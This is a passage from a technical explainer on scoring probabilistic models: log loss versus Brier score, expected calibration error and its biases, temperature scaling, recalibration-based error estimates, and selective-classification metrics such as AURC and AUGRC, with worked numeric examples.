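In the fixed-accuracy example from logistic regression, if the event is "the answer is right", $c$ is 0.9 at every confidence level. The refinement error is therefore always 0.090 for the Brier score and 0.325 for log loss, and the rest of each score is calibration error.

| Confidence | Brier score | Calibration part | Log loss | Calibration part |
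|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.413 | 0.088 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.993 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.507 | 0.182 |
| 0.99995 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.675 |

Both scores are best at 90% confidence because both are proper, but they rank the other rows differently. The Brier score ranks the underconfident model in the top row worst of the four, while log loss ranks it second best and the model with 99.995% confidence worst by far.

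The Brier score can hardly get worse than in the last row. As confidence approaches 100%, the calibration part approaches 0.1², or 0.01, because confidence can exceed accuracy by at most ten percentage points. Log loss has no such limit. It is 6.9 for a wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence and 13.8 for one given with 99.9999% confidence, while the Brier score is almost exactly 1 for both.

Berta and colleagues prove a related result for a linear classifier and two overlapping Gaussian clusters. The refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and the calibration error is zero at exactly one length of that vector. If the weights grow past that length in a fixed direction, calibration error increases but refinement error stays the same. Temperature scaling removes all the calibration error in this setting, but not all of it when a model has memorised noisy labels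 from many overlapping classes.

### Choosing between log loss and the Brier score

Log loss is a better choice than the Brier score when small probabilities matter. Suppose a machine part fails once in 1,000 flights and a model predicts a risk of one in 100,000. The model's expected log loss is 46% higher than that of a correct forecast, but its expected Brier score is only 0.1% higher. An airline comparing models by Brier score would hardly notice that one understated the risk a hundredfold.

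The same sensitivity is a drawback if some test labels are wrong. If a model correctly gives an email a one-in-a-billion chance of being spam, but somebody has mislabelled it as spam, the email adds 20.7 to the total log loss, as much as about 64 typical emails under a calibrated model with 90% accuracy. The same email adds at most 1 to the total Brier score. The Brier score is also steadier where calibration changes sharply during training, and Berta and colleagues suggest using it to choose when to stop training if a developer doesn't want to fit a temperature after every epoch.

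Log loss also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Stating 99% when the truth is 90% adds 0.144 to the expected log loss, while stating 90% when the truth is 99% adds 0.071. The Brier score adds 0.0081 in both cases. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that the economist Reinhard Selten considered this symmetry an advantage of the Brier score. Whether it is one depends on the consequences of each error. For an office that lets high-confidence emails through unchecked, overconfidence is the greater risk.

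With three or more classes, log loss and the Brier score can also rank two forecasts for a single example differently. Suppose a photograph shows a cat. One model gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 50%. Another gives "cat" 45%, "dog" 27.5% and "fox" 27.5%. The first model has the lower log loss, 0.69 compared with 0.80, because it gave the right answer more probability. But its Brier score is worse, at 0.50 compared with 0.45, because the Brier score also penalises it for putting the rest of the probability on one wrong class.

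The Brier score depends partly on how a model spreads probability over the wrong classes, which Bickel considers a weakness. With more than two classes, log loss is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the class that occurred. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for smooth scoring rules, and McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. However, a tester may want to know how the model spreads probability over the wrong classes, and log loss can't show this for a single test example.

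The two scores often rank forecasters similarly. Bickel studied five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each question. The students' rankings under the two scores had a correlation of 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions and 0.991 on the whole exam. In an older experiment that Bickel cites, 72 people forecast share prices in ten sessions, and the correlation within a session was as low as 0.768. The two scores differ most when forecasts are extremely confident, so they may agree less on neural networks that make such forecasts than on the people in these studies. Reporting both takes little extra work and shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of score.

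### Base rates, paired differences and zeros

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" in the central and eastern United States had been correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). If tornadoes occur in 2% of cases, a forecaster who never predicts one is right 98% of the time. Proper scores have the same problem. Always forecasting a 2% chance gives a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks much better than the calibrated model's 0.090 in the table, even though the forecast contains no information about any particular day.

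The usual remedy is a skill score, which for log loss and the Brier score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{model's average loss}}{\text{average loss of the base-rate forecast}}$$

The skill score is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that is no better than the base rate, and negative for one that is worse. If the two classes in the 90% example are equally common, the base-rate forecast is 50% for every input, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. The model with 99.995% confidence has a skill of 0.60 by the Brier score and −0.44 by log loss. By log loss, forecasting 50% every time is better than using this model's probabilities, even though the model is right nine times out of ten. Temperature scaling would raise its log-loss skill to 0.53.

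Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are built from a proper score. A forecaster judged by skill score could sometimes improve her expected score by reporting probabilities she doesn't believe, though for the Brier score this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. The problem doesn't affect a comparison of finished models on one test set, because they all share the same baseline and the skill score ranks them in the same order as the average loss. Comparisons between different test sets are riskier, because some data are easier to predict. A spam filter tested on obvious spam can have a lower loss than a better filter tested on subtle spam.

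A difference between two models may also be due to chance. If both models have forecast the same $n$ examples, the tester should subtract one model's loss from the other's on each example and calculate the standard error from these differences:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the models with 90% and 99.3% confidence each classify the same 1,000 emails and get the same 100 wrong. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0087. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a standard error of 0.012, which is larger than the difference. Pairing the scores email by email gives a standard error of 0.0018, so the difference is almost five standard errors. Pairing helps because both models do badly on the same emails, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each email cancels most of that shared variation.

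This formula assumes that the test examples are independent. A thousand emails from ten spam campaigns contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones, so the tester should calculate the standard error from the ten campaign averages. The formula can also be unreliable for log loss when a few very confident errors make up most of the total loss, because another test set of the same size might contain no such errors or twice as many.

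A forecast of exactly zero makes log loss infinite if the event happens, however good the model's other forecasts are. Some zeros are only rounding. The softmax function never produces a true zero, but a computer rounds very small probabilities down to one. Calculating the loss directly from the logits avoids this:

$$\ell = \ln\Big(\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - z_y$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit. With two classes, if the true class has a logit of 0 and the other has 200, the loss is 200, which is large but finite. The software has to subtract the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, because $e^{z_j}$ may otherwise be too large to store.

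Other zeros are genuine. A model that estimates probabilities by counting gives zero to any outcome it has never seen, such as tails for the coin that landed heads in all three tosses. Many programs replace zeros with a tiny number before calculating log loss, but the result then depends on that number. If the supposedly impossible outcome happens, its log loss is 16.1 with a replacement of $10^{-7}$ and 34.5 with $10^{-15}$. It is better to treat the zero as a fault in the model and correct it before the test, for example by adding imaginary observations to the counts. A tester who does replace zeros should use the same value for every model, choose it before seeing the test results, and report it.

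### Scores for regression

For models that predict a number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has a role like that of the Brier score. If $F(z)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2 \, dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the outcome be at most $z$?" Gneiting and Raftery note that CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and that it equals the absolute error for a forecast of a single number. For the temperature model that was off by 2 degrees, stating a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees instead of 2 raised the log loss from 2.1 to 199, but it raises CRPS only from 1.20 to 1.94 degrees. CRPS still favours the honest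 forecast, but like the Brier score it limits the penalty for false confidence, here to the size of the error.

Many testers also check interval coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's stated intervals. About 95% of outcomes should fall inside its 95% intervals. Haußmann and colleagues stress that correct coverage doesn't show that a model is right, and that coverage is an average which need not hold for any particular input. Gneiting and Raftery illustrate this with a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a series whose variability keeps changing. Three methods of setting 95% intervals all had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. One method produced the narrowest intervals, with an average width of 3.79 compared with 4.00 for the intervals based on the true distribution, because it shrank them to a single point when the series was most variable.

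The trick does worse than the true intervals on a proper interval score. This score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end. The average score was 9.55 for the true intervals, 10.64 for the narrowest ones, and 16.09 for a third method that used the same interval every time.

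### What a single total hides

Bröcker points out that a poorly calibrated forecast can score better than a well-calibrated one that has poor resolution. For example, a spam filter that is right 95% of the time but 99.9% confident in every answer can score better than one that is right 85% of the time and 85% confident in every answer.

| Filter | Brier score | Log loss | Log loss from calibration | Log loss from refinement |
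|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right, 99.9% confident | 0.050 | 0.346 | 0.148 | 0.199 |
| 85% right, 85% confident | 0.128 | 0.423 | 0 | 0.423 |

The overconfident filter does better on both scores, even though it makes 50 times as many errors as its confidence implies. This ranking is reasonable for the forecasts as a whole, because the filter's extra accuracy improves its scores more than its overconfidence worsens them. But someone who read only the totals might conclude that its probabilities were more trustworthy.

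The split also shows that recalibrating the more accurate filter could lower its log loss from 0.346 to 0.199. Recalibration would not help the less accurate filter, because all of its loss comes from failing to tell spam from other email.

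## How is miscalibration measured from a finite test set?

The two spam filters gave every answer the same confidence, so a tester could find their calibration error by counting right answers. But most models give nearly every input a different confidence. A test set may contain only one answer with a confidence of exactly 93.7%, and that answer is either right or wrong. To estimate how often answers are right, the tester has to pool answers with similar confidences, and most of the difficulty in measuring calibration comes from this pooling.

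### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester divides the range of confidence into intervals, called bins, and plots the accuracy of the answers in each bin against their average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

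The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers in the test set. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with a confidence above 50%.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
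|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 0.0025 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 66% | 64% | 2 points | 0.0010 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 76% | 70% | 6 points | 0.0060 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 86% | 80% | 6 points | 0.0120 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 0.0300 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0515, or 5.15 percentage points. The model's average confidence is 89.65% and its accuracy is 85%, a difference of 4.65 points. ECE is higher because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, which offsets some of its overconfidence elsewhere in the overall averages but not in ECE. Some researchers instead report the largest gap (6 points here), and others the root mean square of the gaps (5.2 points), which gives large gaps more weight.

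A low ECE doesn't show that a model is useful, since even a constant 50% forecast can be perfectly calibrated. If the model in the table stated 85% confidence in every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would no longer help users tell doubtful answers from safe ones. A proper score would penalise this loss of information, so testers should report one alongside ECE.

### Equal-count bins and classwise error

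Bins usually have equal widths. *Understanding Model Calibration*, a 2025 introduction to ECE, points out that modern models' confidences are so high that most answers fall in the last few bins. Errors within a crowded bin can then cancel. Suppose the top bin has 300 answers with 92% confidence, of which 97% are right, and 300 with 99% confidence, of which 94% are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 95.5%, so the bin's gap is zero even though every confidence in it is off by five points.

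Equal-count bins reduce this problem. The tester sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of equal count, so the bins are narrower where answers are denser. With 300 or fewer answers per bin, the two kinds of answer would fall into separate bins and the five-point gaps would appear.

Basic ECE also uses only the probability of the predicted class. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe a patient for whom a diagnostic system gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. Suppose 1,000 patients get this forecast, and 500 turn out to have a benign tumour, 300 the aggressive cancer and 200 another condition. Basic ECE is zero because the system predicts "benign" with 50% confidence and is right half the time, even though the system understates the risk of aggressive cancer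 threefold.

Classwise ECE makes the same calculation for each class separately. For class $k$, the tester bins all inputs by the probability the model gave to $k$ and compares it with how often $k$ occurred. The results are then averaged over the classes:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \text{conf}_k(B_{m,k})\big|$$

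For the 1,000 patients, the gaps are 0, 20 and 20 points, so classwise ECE is 13.3 points. Kumar and colleagues allow unequal weights, so a hospital could make the aggressive cancer count for more. Classwise ECE also reveals errors that differ between classes. If a model predicts "cat" and "dog" equally often, always with 80% confidence, and is right for 90% of its "cat" predictions but 70% of its "dog" predictions, the two errors cancel in basic ECE.

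Classwise ECE averages the calibration error over classes, so it is misleadingly small when there are many classes. Each input's probabilities sum to one, so with $K$ classes the average cannot exceed $2/K$, which is 0.002 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Summing the per-class errors instead of averaging them avoids this problem.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Narrower bins leave less room for errors to cancel, but any bin leaves some. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true one. They also show that for any set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. For example, a model might give probabilities between 49% and 51% to an event that always happens at half of those values and never at the other half.

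They tested how much this matters with VGG16, an image network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to choose equal-count bins, and measured the calibration error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice as high with more bins. They concluded that earlier research had underestimated calibration error. However, sampling noise also increases with the number of bins and could account for some of the rise.

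### Sampling noise in a calibrated model

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains $m$ answers, all with confidence $p$. The accuracy in the bin will still differ from $p$ by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error, whichever direction it goes. The expected gap is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a finite bin will usually differ from its confidence because of sampling noise. When the model is 90% confident in every answer in the bin, the expected absolute difference is about 0.024 for 100 answers and 0.0024 for 10,000. Reducing the noise tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

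For the 1,000 answers in the table above, a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an ECE of about 0.016 on average. The measured ECE of 0.0515 is well above that, so the model is almost certainly miscalibrated. But its underconfidence in the lowest bin could easily be due to chance, which typically produces a gap of about 5.6 points in a bin of 50 answers at 55% confidence.

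Choosing the number of bins therefore involves a trade-off. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at about 90% confidence, its expected ECE is 0.024 with 10 equal-count bins, about 0.07 with 100, and 0.18 with a separate bin for each answer. A larger test set does not reduce that last figure, because each answer has a gap of 0.1 if it is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, which averages 0.18.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) sets out two requirements that this example helps to explain. A measure is complete if it goes to zero for a calibrated model as the test set grows, and sound if it does not go to zero for a miscalibrated one. ECE without bins is not complete. ECE with fixed bins is complete but not sound, because errors within a bin can cancel however large the test set is.

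Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured how far ECE is from the true calibration error for realistic models. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image networks, generated artificial test results from those curves, and compared the measured error with the true one, which they could calculate. ECE could be too high or too low, and it was furthest off for perfectly calibrated models, so it is less reliable for models that are better calibrated. Equal-count bins were consistently less biased than equal-width ones.

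The bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, the researchers used ECE to choose among three methods and compared that choice with the one given by their best estimate of the true error. The choices matched for only three networks.

A tester can check whether noise alone could explain the measured ECE by simulating a calibrated model with the same confidences. This means randomly marking each answer right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, calculating ECE, and repeating the process a thousand times. If the real ECE falls within the usual range of the simulated ones, the test has found no evidence of miscalibration.

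### Corrected estimates and certified limits

Meteorologists worked out a correction for the noise in the squared version of ECE. For a bin with $m$ answers, confidence $s$ and accuracy $\hat{y}$, it replaces the squared gap with

$$(s-\hat{y})^2 - \frac{\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})}{m-1}$$

Suppose 87 of 100 answers with 90% confidence are right. Subtracting the correction of 0.0011 from the squared gap of 0.0009 gives a slightly negative value, so a three-point gap in a bin of this size is no evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but only to its square root for the corrected one. Noise adds to the uncorrected estimate in every bin, but after the correction it is as likely to be negative as positive, so it partly cancels across bins.

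Roelofs and colleagues propose another method, ECE-sweep, which uses as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They reason that a sensible model should be right more often when it is more confident. Using ECE-sweep led to the right choice of recalibration method for seven of the ten networks. It was more accurate than the meteorologists' correction for miscalibrated models, but less accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. Even with ECE-sweep, detecting a calibration error of two percentage points took over 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above ten points could be detected.

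None of these methods gives a guarantee for the original, unbinned probabilities. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* that no amount of data can provide one without some assumption about how true frequency varies with confidence. Assuming only that it varies continuously doesn't help, since a continuous curve can still swing up and down between any two observed confidences.

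Two methods give a guaranteed upper limit on the calibration error of a two-class model. The first assumes a limit on the total rise and fall of the calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability. This is reasonable if higher predicted probabilities always go with higher observed frequencies. The second moves each predicted probability at random by about two percentage points, which smooths the curve whatever its original shape. This barely affected how well three classifiers separated the two classes.

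Certifying the calibration error to within one or two percentage points took about 10 million examples, and in theory halving the margin takes eight times as many. Ordinary ECE needed far less data on three of four artificial curves, but on the fourth its estimation error stayed large as the data grew. A tester can't tell from the ECE alone which case applies.

### How much data high confidence needs

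Very high confidence is especially hard to confirm. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99.9% confidence and all of them are right. If its true error rate were $e$, the chance of this would be $(1-e)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $e$ is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out error rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level. But 99.9% confidence implies an error rate of 0.1%, so the true rate could still be about three times that.

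If a model gives $n$ answers without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires 3,000 error-free answers, and a limit of 0.01% requires 30,000. But a model whose error rate is exactly 0.1% would make about three errors in 3,000 answers, and would have only a 5% chance of making none. Estimating its error rate to within a fifth of the true value requires about 100 errors, and therefore about 100,000 answers.

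If every answer had 99.9% confidence and 99.7% were right, ECE would be only 0.002. Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect than such a small gap. The spam classifier was 99.99% confident but made 100 errors in 1,000 emails, so its overconfidence would have been clear after the first few dozen.

### Temperature scaling

If a test shows that a model is miscalibrated, developers can often correct its probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

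$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For example, logits of 20, 10 and 0 give a confidence of 99.995%. A temperature of 10 reduces the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence to 66.5%. The predicted class stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set, which takes a fraction of a second.

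Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods, including matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted mixture of all the logits. They measured ECE with 15 bins.

| Network and data | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.83% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% | Did not converge |
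| Small text network, Reuters news | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fits about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 images, and it made calibration worse. Temperature scaling fits one parameter and outperformed every other method on most of the image tasks. It did not help on the Reuters articles, where the network was already well calibrated. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, noise alone can produce an ECE of about 1%, so the 1.26% on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling may be close to a perfectly calibrated network's score.

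A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose half of a two-class model's answers have 99% confidence and half have 80%, and 90% of each half are right. The best temperature is about 1.5, which changes the confidences to 95.5% and 71.6%. The first half is still overconfident, and the second is more underconfident than before. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ensembles, which can be overconfident on inputs unlike the training data and underconfident on familiar ones. Its method fits two numbers, a temperature for the individual networks and a factor that widens or narrows the disagreement between them. On text classification tasks, it reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing methods.

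### Calibration error as the loss that recalibration removes

Recalibration also offers a way to measure calibration error without bins. If correcting a model's probabilities lowers its loss, they must have been wrong, and the size of the drop shows by how much. Berta and colleagues turn this into a theorem in their work on early stopping. Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ under any proper scoring rule, and let $g$ be a function that takes the model's probabilities and returns new ones. Then

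$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g R(g \circ f)$$

$$\text{calibration error} = R(f) - \min_g R(g \circ f)$$

where $g \circ f$ means applying $g$ to the output of $f$, and the minimum is over practically all possible functions.

The proof relies on the fact that $g$ takes only the model's forecast as input, so it must return the same output for every example with the same forecast. For each such group of examples, a proper score is lowest on average when the forecast equals the class frequencies in that group. The best $g$ therefore replaces each forecast with those frequencies, which removes all the calibration error and leaves the refinement error.

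In practice, a tester can't search all possible functions and has to choose a limited family, such as temperature scaling. If the best function in that family leaves some calibration error behind, the measured drop in loss underestimates the error. In the example with 99% and 80% confidence, the true calibration error is 0.091 in log loss, but the best temperature removes only 0.026 of it, less than a third.

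A very flexible family has the opposite problem if the tester fits and scores the function on the same data. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 87 happen to be right. Changing 90% to 87% lowers the average log loss on those answers by 0.0046, which looks like calibration error. On new answers, the same change would raise the expected loss by 0.0043. Scoring on separate data therefore prevents noise from being counted as miscalibration. The expected drop in loss on new data can't exceed the true calibration error, so the estimate is, on average, a lower bound.

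Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, extend this method to the absolute gap that ordinary ECE is meant to measure. They divide the test set into five parts and score each part with a recalibration function fitted on the other four. For a two-class model that gives example $i$ a probability $f_i$, with outcome $y_i$ equal to 1 or 0, the estimate is the average of

$$\text{sign}\big(\hat{g}(f_i) - f_i\big)\,(y_i - f_i)$$

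The recalibration function $\hat{g}$ only has to show whether each probability is too high or too low. Suppose an event happens in 90 of 100 cases where the model gave it 99%, and $\hat{g}$ correctly lowers the probability. Each of the 90 cases contributes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and each of the other 10 contributes 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, which averages to the true gap of 0.09. If $\hat{g}$ gets the direction wrong, the estimate falls, but that mistake is most likely where the gap is small and matters least.

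The researchers compared their method with existing ones on 344 classifiers for tabular data. To know the true calibration error, they used another model to learn each classifier's calibration curve from real outcomes, then drew new outcomes from that curve. On two-class tasks, most methods that fit and score on the same data overestimated the absolute gap in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate for all three versions of calibration error they tested.

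V-ECE still tends to be too low. Its typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute gap with two classes and 72% with more. For squared gaps, the figures were 37% and 30%. On two-class tasks, ordinary ECE with equal-count bins was about as accurate as V-ECE, and methods that fit and score on the same data were better than V-ECE at ranking models by their absolute gap. The researchers also prove that no method can be unbiased, even in the simplest case.

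### Stopping when refinement error is lowest

The theorem also lets researchers track calibration error and refinement error separately during training, by fitting a temperature after every epoch. Berta and colleagues did this and found that the two errors reach their minimums at different times. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, refinement error kept falling after the validation loss reached its minimum, but calibration error rose by more, so the loss increased. They trained this network without weight decay to make the effect easier to see, so it may be smaller in ordinary training.

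The table compares the average test log losses for the two ways of choosing the epoch. Both columns include temperature scaling of the final network.

| Images | Network | Lowest validation loss | Lowest loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
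| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| House numbers | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain was about 3% on CIFAR-100 and close to zero on the house-number dataset. Accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, but fell from 73.2% to 73.0% on CIFAR-100.

The researchers fitted and scored each temperature on the same validation set, which risks overfitting. The risk is small because they fitted only one number, and a version that used separate data did no better on tabular tasks. On those tasks, the advantage became clear only with about 10,000 examples, including 1,600 for validation. A model can also make no errors on a small validation set, in which case the best temperature approaches zero and every confidence approaches 100%. To prevent this, they mixed in the uniform distribution with a weight of $1/(N+1)$ for $N$ validation examples.

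Refinement error can reach its minimum before calibration error does. For logistic regression on two Gaussian clusters, the researchers calculated both errors as they weakened the penalty on large weights, which has a similar effect to training for longer. Calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were equally informative, as in the image networks, but refinement error did when a few informative features were mixed with many poor ones. Choosing the penalty that minimized refinement error and then rescaling the weights lowered the log loss in both cases, by up to 25% where the two minimums were far apart.

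## Can a test set show whether a model knows which answers to doubt?

A calibrated model can assign the same confidence to every answer, which doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. For that, its confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A tester can check this on an ordinary test set with one label per example. It is much harder to tell whether the model's uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes or from gaps in what it has learned.

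### Ranking answers by confidence

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for correctness. The tester moves a confidence threshold from high to low and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is random or always the same.

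AUROC can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model gives ten answers and, ranked from most to least confident, the fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Its AUROC is 0.86. A better model has the same confidences but gets the ninth and tenth answers right. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but AUROC drops to 0.44, because the only remaining error has higher confidence than five of the nine correct answers. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues therefore warn in *ECUASn* (2026) against comparing AUROC between systems that give different answers. On 455 trivia questions, the small language model Qwen3.5 9B got 25.1% wrong and had an AUROC of 0.923, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 6.4% wrong and had an AUROC of 0.855.

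The risk–coverage curve also depends on the model's accuracy. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, starting with the most confident, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. Suppose a model gives five answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the risk is zero for the first four coverage levels and 0.2 when the user accepts all five, so the mean risk is 0.04. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the mean is 0.457. This mean is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

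### A few confident errors can dominate the curve

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives far too much weight to a few very confident errors. It proposes replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of accepted answers. The area under the new curve is the AUGRC. The table shows how both measures for the five answers depend on where the wrong one ranks.

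| Place of the wrong answer | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th (least confident) | 1 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.08 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 1st (most confident) | 0 | 0.457 | 0.20 |

Each time the wrong answer moves up one place in the ranking, it passes one right answer. AUGRC rises by 0.04 with every move, but AURC rises by 0.05 when the wrong answer moves from fifth to fourth place and by 0.20 when it moves from second to first.

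On a large test set, with accuracy $a$, AUGRC has a simple formula:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Doubling AUGRC gives the probability that, of two answers picked at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. AUGRC always improves if accuracy or AUROC rises while the other stays fixed.

AURC lacks this property. Suppose two models each give ten answers, ranked from most to least confident. The first model's errors are in first and tenth place, and the second's are in fourth, fifth and sixth. The second model is less accurate (70% against 80%) and ranks its answers less well (an AUROC of 0.43 against 0.50), but it has the better AURC (0.259 against 0.303, where lower is better). AUGRC, for which lower is also better, puts the models in the sensible order, with 0.11 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

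Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on the CIFAR-10 test set. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra option to abstain. DeepGamblers was more accurate and ranked its answers better, but dropout had the better AURC. A handful of very confident errors among DeepGamblers' 446 caused the reversal, and the photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore penalise a model heavily for labelling mistakes in the test set.

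The choice of measure often changes which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence by each measure on six datasets, and the top three differed between measures on five of them. They still recommend selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold. A patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong, and the rejected cases don't matter to her.

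### Measuring regret with repeated labels

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble, are meant to show which predictions are uncertain because the model lacks knowledge. To check such an estimate directly, a tester would need to know the model's regret on each input, which depends on the true probabilities.

One label per input doesn't give us the true probabilities. If a model gives a patient a 90% risk of infection and the patient turns out to be infected, the log loss is 0.105 whether the true risk was 70% or 90%, so we can't calculate the regret from it.

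*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using images that many people have labelled. Its main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 45 of 50 people label an image "cat", the reference probability of "cat" is 90%. The paper also uses eight image collections from the DCIC suite, on subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, for which people guessed ages from photos of faces.

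The regret is easy to calculate when every image has a reference distribution. If the reference gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the model gives "cat" 55%, the regret is 0.29 in log loss and 0.245 in the Brier score summed over both classes. The regret in accuracy is zero, because the model still predicts the more likely class.

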